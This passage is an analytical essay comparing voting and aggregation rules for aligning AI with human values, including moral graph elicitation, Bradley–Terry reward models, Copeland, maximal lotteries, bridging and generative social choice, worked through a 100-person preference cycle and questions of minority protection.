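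A message can also belong to more than one context, as when an overwhelmed parent asks how to motivate a child. The graph may have one winning value for distress and another for motivation, but no judgments about which of the two should come first. The developers could add a context for overwhelmed parents of unmotivated children, but it would start with no votes.

### How much the situation matters

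Separate rankings are worth their drawbacks only if people's judgments vary with context. The trial came closest to measuring this in a test of whether values gathered for one scenario apply to another. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants cards from the scenario they had chosen, mixed with cards from the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply in the chosen scenario. Participants selected 38.2% of the cards they saw from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the others.

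This supports the claim that values cards generalise. If the cards were useful only in the scenarios that produced them, participants should have chosen far more cards from their own scenarios. Generalisation matters because a chatbot will be used in many situations that no participant discussed.

However, the software selected the cards in a way that favoured this result. It took the 12 cards with the highest share of votes and the 12 newest, then showed each participant the six closest to their own value. Someone who had chosen the parenting scenario would therefore see a card about abortion only if it resembled what they already cared about. The test shows that people are about equally willing to apply such cards whichever scenario they came from, but a randomly chosen card might do much worse outside its own scenario. The 500 participants saw at most 3,000 cards in total, six each, so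 the test could also have missed a real difference of three or four percentage points.

The near-identical figures also give reason to doubt that contexts are useful. If cards from a question about the January 6 rioters suit a parent as well as cards from the parenting question, knowing the scenario doesn't help much in choosing a value. Dividing the votes by context might then make each edge less reliable without making the model's behaviour more appropriate.

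But a scenario can contain several contexts, and the test was about which values were wise to apply, not which were wiser than others. Candour and kindness might both be wise in all three scenarios, while people's view of which is wiser changes from one context to another. The cards could then generalise even though the edges don't. This would let Edelman and colleagues keep both their demands, that a model of values should account for context and guide decisions in new situations.

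Researchers could test whether context changes support for a move by giving randomly chosen groups the same story under different context labels, and one group the story with no label. If support hardly changed, they could pool the votes and get more reliable edges. If it changed a lot, the separate rankings would be worth the extra votes. The trial's existing data could give a rough first answer for any moves that participants judged in several contexts. Researchers could shuffle the context labels among the votes on each move thousands of times and check whether support varies more between the real contexts than between the shuffled ones.

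## Comparison with voting rules for AI alignment

However a developer divides the contexts, each one needs a rule for choosing a winner from the votes. PageRank is one such rule, AI developers already use several others, and researchers have proposed more. Most of these rules use people's opinions of chatbot answers or short statements, but they could work on values cards too. The 100 people whose majorities form a cycle are a good test case: 40 rank A over B over C, 35 rank B over C over A, and 25 rank C over A over B.

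### Reward models and the Borda count

In RLHF, the developer uses raters' comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer z is

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 raises the chance to about 73%.

Fitting these scores is a form of estimation that also settles disagreements between raters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theorem that links this method to the Borda count. If the developer knows what share of people prefers each answer to each alternative, and every answer can have its own score, the best-fitting scores rank the answers exactly by Borda score. An answer's Borda score here is the chance that a random person prefers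 it to a randomly drawn alternative.

The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change to any one score can't improve the result. Taking the derivative shows that the model's average prediction for each answer must then match the facts:

Borda(y) = the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the alternatives z

The alternatives come from the same pool for every answer, so the right-hand side is always the same increasing function of r(y). One answer therefore has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

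For the 100 people, the Borda count gives B 110 points, A 105 and C 85. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their comparisons also ranks B first and predicts that 52% of them prefer B to A, when only 35% do. The model can't fit the data well because it places the three options on a single scale, while the majority preferences form a cycle.

B wins as a compromise because only 25 people rank it last, compared with 35 for A and 40 for C. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over those backed by a narrower majority. Critics object that this rewards bland answers.

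Further training can turn a small lead in score into a large lead in probability. RLHF trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and a higher β means a weaker penalty. B's fitted score is only 0.07 above A's. If all three answers start equally likely, a β of 10 gives B 65% and A 33%, while a β of 100 gives B over 99%.

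The Borda count is also sensitive to clones. Suppose the pool includes A′, a rewording of A that everyone ranks next to A. With four options, a first place earns 3 points, and A and A′ together get 310 points while B and C get 145 each. At least one of the two copies therefore gets 155 points or more and wins, though nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. This matters in RLHF because language models readily produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

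Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and co-authors that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. Two near-copies therefore roughly share the weight that one of them would have alone. If people's preferences vary smoothly across that space, adding a near-copy barely changes the scores.

A weighted Bradley–Terry model could suit a moral graph, because the software already computes embeddings of the cards. A developer who used it to rank cards wouldn't need to decide whether two similar cards represent the same value. But the ranking would depend on the embeddings, and two cards about honesty could have similar embeddings while directing attention to different things.

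### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Many developers keep only the raters' majority choice for each pair of answers before fitting the reward model. In the same idealised setting, the model then ranks answers by Copeland score, the number of head-to-head majority contests an answer wins.

The Copeland rule always ranks an option first if it beats every other by majority, but the Borda count may not. If 51 people rank A over B over C and 49 rank B over C over A, A beats both of the others, but the Borda count gives B 149 points and A 102. The Borda count isn't obviously wrong here, since 49 people rank A last.

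In the 100-person cycle, each value wins one contest and loses one, so all three tie. Adding A′ changes this result too. If everyone ranks A just above A′, A and C win two contests each and B wins one.

Majority labels treat a 51–49 split like a unanimous vote, as a moral graph does if it stores only accepted edges.

### Unanimity in a trained reward model

The results so far assume that each answer can have its own score. In practice, a reward model must score answers that nobody has rated, so it calculates scores from an answer's features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues studied a simple version of this problem, called linear social choice, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). Each answer is represented by a list of numbers, and both the voters' preferences and the learned reward come from weighted sums of those numbers. They proved that standard ways of fitting the reward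 can violate the Pareto condition, meaning that the model can score one answer above another even when every voter prefers the second.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this happens with a single voter. Here is a version of their example with specific numbers:

| Answer | Features | Voter's score (weights 0.5 and 1) | Learned score (weights close to 1 and 0) |
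|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.005 | −0.01 |

The voter prefers c to b, but the model scores b higher. Hollender and Kraiczy limit the overall size of the model's weights, so putting more weight on one feature leaves less for the others. Putting almost all of it on the first feature separates answer a clearly from b and c, which improves the fit more than ranking b and c correctly would, because the difference between them is tiny. With several voters, disagreements can restrict the weights similarly without an explicit limit.

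The same violation can occur with more flexible models, including polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards satisfy the Pareto condition if the training comparisons have equal length and cover all directions of the feature space evenly. Even then, the model can contradict a majority ranking that has no cycles.

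Ge and colleagues proposed a different rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that some linear reward could put there and picks the one with the highest Copeland score, but it never ranks an answer above one that everybody prefers to it. If each voter's own ranking fits the linear model, the rule satisfies the Pareto condition and follows the majority ranking when there is no cycle.

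It breaks ties by comparing the options' margins of victory and defeat in order. For the 100 people, starting with the largest margin favours B, which beats C by 50 votes. Starting with the smallest would favour A, whose only defeat is by 20 votes.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measures how far a linear reward falls short when its features can't express the ranking that people want. If three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings, and neither puts the answer with value 1 first. The paper gives each answer a separate correction, called slack, and calculates the smallest total slack that satisfies the Pareto and majority conditions. When majorities form a cycle, it drops enough of the majority conditions to break the cycle but never drops a unanimous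 preference.

Slack exists only for answers in the training data, so it can't help with new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a method that makes the linear part violate fewer conditions by itself. On a dataset with real annotators, the method produced about 16% fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model.

These results matter for moral graphs because Klingefjord and colleagues suggest training a reward model directly on the graph. The developer would write an answer for each value in a context and order the answers by the values' positions. Even if the ranking of the values respected every unanimous judgment, the reward model might not. Ge and colleagues also proved that no rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can guarantee the Pareto condition with a linear reward, which is another reason to keep the vote counts behind the edges.

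### Choosing answers by lottery

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a model through a game between two models, without scoring answers. Each is trained to produce the answer that people are more likely to prefer. Training aims for an equilibrium, where no other model would beat the trained model more than half the time on average.

Halpern and colleagues show that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery when there is one prompt with a fixed list of answers and no penalty for drifting from the original model. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the answers so that no other lottery beats it on average. If one answer beats every other by majority, it gets 100% of the probability.

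In the 100-person cycle, A beats B by 30 votes, B beats C by 50, and C beats A by 20. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 50%, B 20% and C 30%. Against A, the lottery wins by 20 votes when it draws C (30% of the time) and loses by 30 when it draws B (20% of the time), so its average margin is zero. The average is also zero against B and against C. B, the Borda winner, has the lowest probability. Without C, A would get 100%, so B's probability depends on whether C is an option.

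Adding an exact copy of an option to a maximal lottery only splits that option's probability between the two, but adding a near-copy can change the probabilities of other options. Suppose 100 people prefer X to Y by 51 to 49, so X gets 100% of the probability. The pool then gains X′, a rewording of X that 98 of them rank next to X. If X′ beats X and loses to Y, both by 51 to 49, the three options form a cycle with equal margins and each gets a third of the probability. Y's probability therefore rises from zero to a third.

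NLHF has the best known guarantee on welfare. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the average welfare of the best possible choice and that of the rule's choice. Let η describe how strongly people's choices depend on how much better one answer is for them. When η is large, the distortion of NLHF's maximal lottery is at most about η/2, and no rule using the same anonymous comparisons can do better. The Borda winner's distortion is at least about η and may be much higher. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for moral graphs, and a proof would need an assumption about how judgments of wisdom relate to welfare.

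A lottery reflects disagreement instead of hiding it, but two parents who ask the same question may get advice based on different values. That is easier to accept for a choice between writing styles than for advice about an abortion.

### Bridging and Collective Constitutional AI

Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic tested in 2023, uses the online platform Polis to write a constitution for a chatbot. Participants submit statements and vote on them. The software groups participants who vote alike and chooses statements by bridging, which favors those with support across the groups.

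*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) defines a simple bridging score for two groups as the lower of their rates of agreement. Suppose 90% of an 80-person group and 10% of a 20-person group agree with a statement. The statement has 74% support overall but a bridging score of 10%, so it ranks below a statement that 60% of each group supports. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), Remesh, another deliberation platform, also ranks statements by bridging.

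To apply bridging to the 100-person cycle, suppose everyone agrees with their top two values. If the software treats the three blocks of voters as separate groups, each value scores zero because one group rejects it entirely. If it finds only two groups, A wins when it combines the 40 with the 35, and B wins when it combines the 25 with either other block. The software forms groups from votes on all the statements, so votes on an unrelated statement could change the result.

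Klingefjord and colleagues think bridging makes the resulting principles vague, which is plausible because people can agree with a vague statement for different reasons. But *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found no significant relationship between ambiguity and bridging in four Polis datasets. The vagueness may come from asking a broad question about rules for a chatbot. If so, a better question would help more than a different voting rule.

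Their other, stronger objection is that a constitution doesn't establish which principle should take priority when two conflict, so the language model has to decide during training. A moral graph is at least meant to settle such conflicts openly, context by context.

### A slate instead of a winner

Generative social choice uses a language model to write statements that represent a population, then selects a short list of them, called a slate. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish and colleagues (2023) define a fair slate by a condition called balanced justified representation. For n people and k statements, the procedure must match each person to one statement, with about n/k people per statement. The slate fails if some group of at least n/k people all rate the same statement at or above a certain level, but each rates their assigned statement below that level.

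With 100 people and five statements, a group of 20 is large enough to make such a claim. If all 20 would rate a statement about respect for elders at 8 out of 10, the condition guarantees that at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate 8 or higher, but it doesn't guarantee this for all 20.

Balance also prevents small groups from getting too much space. If 90% of people hold an opinion and 10% hold the opposite, a slate with one statement for each gives both sides equal space. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) call such a slate potentially misleading in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*. Their version of the condition requires the space given to an opinion to reflect how common it is.

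The condition doesn't guarantee Pareto efficiency. Suppose a slate for two people can hold only one statement. One person rates statement s at 10 and statement t at 9, and the other rates s at 2 and t at 1. Both prefer s, but choosing t still satisfies the condition, because there is no single rating level that s meets and t falls below for both people.

For the 100-person cycle, a slate of three would naturally contain A, B and C. That slate is useful for showing a legislature what people think, but a chatbot still has to choose an answer. It could describe all three perspectives, although an overwhelmed parent may want advice more than a survey of opinion.

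### The rules side by side

*Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) distinguishes between requiring a rule to be Pareto-efficient and requiring an outcome to be Pareto-optimal. A case study such as the 2023 trial can show at most that one outcome was good, whereas the axioms concern what a rule does with every possible profile. Showing that a rule satisfies an axiom therefore requires a proof, though one counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't.

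A moral graph ranks a majority winner first when votes are complete. Suppose a majority judges a value W wiser than every other value, and no majority accepts a move away from W. Every other value then has an edge to W, so W ranks first by the same argument as for unanimous judgments. As in the unanimous case, the argument fails when votes are missing.

| Rule | Input | Output | Result for the 100-person cycle |
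|---|---|---|---|
| Moral graph with PageRank | Judgments of moves between cards | A ranking for each context | All three tie |
| Borda (idealised reward model) | Comparisons | A score for each option | B wins |
| Copeland | Majority choice on each pair | Number of wins | All three tie |
| Maximal lottery (idealised NLHF) | Comparisons | Probabilities | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% |
| Bridging | Agreement with statements | A score for each statement | All score zero with three groups |
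| Generative social choice | Ratings of statements | A slate | All three on a slate of three |

The next table compares their properties. "Example" means that a counterexample shows the failure.

| Rule | Pareto | Majority winner first | Independence | Clones harmless | Minority protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral graph with PageRank | Proved for complete votes and transitive judgments; fails with missing votes (example) | Proved for complete votes; fails with missing votes (example) | Fails (example) | Fails (example) | No guarantee by majority (example); effect of the trial's stricter filters unknown |
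| Borda | Proved; can fail with linear rewards (example) | Fails (example) | Fails (example) | Fails (example) | No guarantee (example) |
| Copeland | Proved; can fail with linear rewards (example) | Proved | Fails (by Arrow's theorem) | Fails (example) | No guarantee (example) |
| Maximal lottery | Proved | Proved | Fails for probabilities (example) | Proved for exact copies; fails for near-copies (example) | None against a majority winner (proved) |
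| Bridging | Holds when everyone accepts one statement and rejects the other | Fails (example) | Holds if the groups are fixed; otherwise fails (example) | Other scores unchanged if the groups are fixed | Any group the software identifies can keep a score low |
| Generative social choice | Fails (example) | Doesn't apply to a slate | Doesn't apply to a slate | Exact copies don't make a fair slate unfair | Part of the definition, for groups of at least n/k |

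Nobody knows how often missing votes changed a winner in the trial.

### A minority that loses on every edge

Suppose 80 of 100 parents judge curiosity wiser than respect for elders, and the other 20 judge the reverse. Under majority rule, the graph gets an edge from respect to curiosity and none in the other direction. If the other comparisons go the same way, respect gets no incoming edges and keeps only its base score. This could happen in every context, and the model would then never follow the value that a fifth of the parents consider wisest.

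The Borda count, Copeland and maximal lotteries also choose curiosity every time when these are the only two options. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that RLHF can give minority groups too little weight. According to Halpern and colleagues, strong optimisation in later training can make this worse by concentrating a model on a few high-scoring answers and further amplifying the majority's views. So a moral graph is no worse than the usual methods here, but it isn't clearly better.

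Whether this is unfair depends on why people disagree, which a vote of 80 to 20 doesn't show. If the 20 parents have misunderstood what curiosity involves, letting them decide a fifth of the answers would spread their mistake. But if respect for elders is a separate good that they live by, the majority's view that they no longer need it is weak evidence.

MGE gives unusual insights a chance, as in the example of the doctor's bedside manner. But it doesn't protect a group whose value other people don't understand or don't share.

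Balancing values might help, but they have a similar weakness. One such card might describe following a child's interests while teaching them to listen to their grandparents. The graph would gain an edge from respect for elders to this card if 55 of the 80 parents in the majority accepted the move, even if all 20 in the minority rejected it. The graph would then show that the new value had replaced the old one, although nobody who held the old one agreed.

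The October 2023 test for opposition could block both edges, but only if the minority is large enough to count as substantial and enough of its members see the question.

A better safeguard would follow from the definition of "wiser". The people who hold a value know most about whether they still need it, so the developers could require a majority of them, as well as a majority of all voters, before adding an edge that leads away from it. Respect for elders would then stay unbeaten until most of the people who hold it accepted something else. A group attached to a slogan could use this rule to resist a real improvement, though the interview is supposed to filter out slogans. The trial was also too small to use this rule, since 500 participants and 85 values average about six people per value.

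Other rules protect minorities more directly. A random dictatorship picks one person at random and follows their preferences, so respect for elders would win 20% of the time. In the 100-person cycle, it would choose A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%. It gives nobody a reason to misreport their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under their linear assumptions, a single model can give each person the same welfare they would get on average under a random dictatorship. They also derive methods that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. A moral graph would need welfare data to use such a limit.

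A single rule can also share influence over time. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) found that a fixed linear ranking rule can achieve a form of proportionality over a long series of decisions. A moral graph also makes a series of decisions, one for each context, but its rule doesn't account for who lost in other contexts.

Another approach gives minorities a limited veto. In the early 1980s, Hervé Moulin studied the proportional veto core, in which a group can block a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the population. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* discusses this idea for choosing among an unlimited number of statements. In the 100-person cycle, the 40 people who rank C last and the 35 who rank A last are each more than a third of the population, so each group can block one of the three options. The 25 who rank B last are too few to block it, so B remains.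 With only two options, though, a minority of 20% can't block either option.

### The comparison with Polis

Klingefjord and colleagues compared MGE with Collective Constitutional AI in two Polis studies of 300 people each. In the first, they repeated Anthropic's study, starting with 25 of its original comments and asking people to help choose rules for a chatbot. In the second, they asked how ChatGPT should respond to the Christian girl considering an abortion, starting with 25 first responses from the MGE interviews.

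Participants then answered survey questions on a five-point scale, including whether their submissions expressed what they cared about and whether they trusted the process. Klingefjord and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as agreement, and MGE scored higher on every relevant question.

The surveys are evidence that people liked taking part in moral graph elicitation (MGE) more than exchanging short comments. This matters because legitimacy depends partly on how people experience a process. But the surveys measured opinions of the process, and a personal interview would probably make people feel better represented than an exchange of short comments, whatever rule later counted the votes.

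The studies therefore don't compare aggregation rules on the same inputs. Even in the second study, Polis received people's opening messages rather than the values cards that interviews produced from such messages. The people, material and questions all differed, so the survey can't show how PageRank performs against bridging. No one trained models on the two results and compared their answers, either.

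The trial may already contain the data for a fairer comparison. Participants chose which cards would be wise to apply in their scenario, which is similar to voting on Polis, and the researchers knew their political affiliation. They could give each card a bridging score based on its support among Republicans and Democrats, then compare the scores with the PageRank winners. The estimates would be rough, since each card was shown only about 35 times on average and the software didn't choose the cards at random.

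### Using another rule on the same cards

The interview, the cards and the stories don't depend on PageRank, so a developer could keep them and use a different rule to rank the cards. For example, a Bradley–Terry model could rank them from the wisdom judgments. A vote that someone became wiser would count as a win for the new value, and a vote that they became less wise would count as a win for the old one. If a voter considered the two values parallel concerns, each could get half a win, which is how the Borda result handles ties. This scoring requires the four-answer format.

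A maximal lottery would suit values that participants deliberately left unranked. If igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment are both unbeaten, and nobody considers either wiser, then any mix of the two is a maximal lottery, so the rule doesn't rank them. In the earlier graph where ten values lead to B and B leads to C, the rule never selects B, but the missing comparisons leave several lotteries possible.

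A developer could apply bridging to edges instead of statements, so that an edge enters the graph only if it has enough support in each party. The developer could also choose a proportional slate of cards for each context and have the model consider all of them.

The cards themselves could act as voters. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle in a constitution as a voter that compares answers, where one principle ranks the more helpful answer higher and another the less toxic one. Several unbeaten cards could similarly each judge a chatbot's possible replies to a parent. If every card ranks one reply above another, that reply should get a higher reward, which is a Pareto condition the developer could test directly. The developer would still need to decide how to weight the cards' votes.
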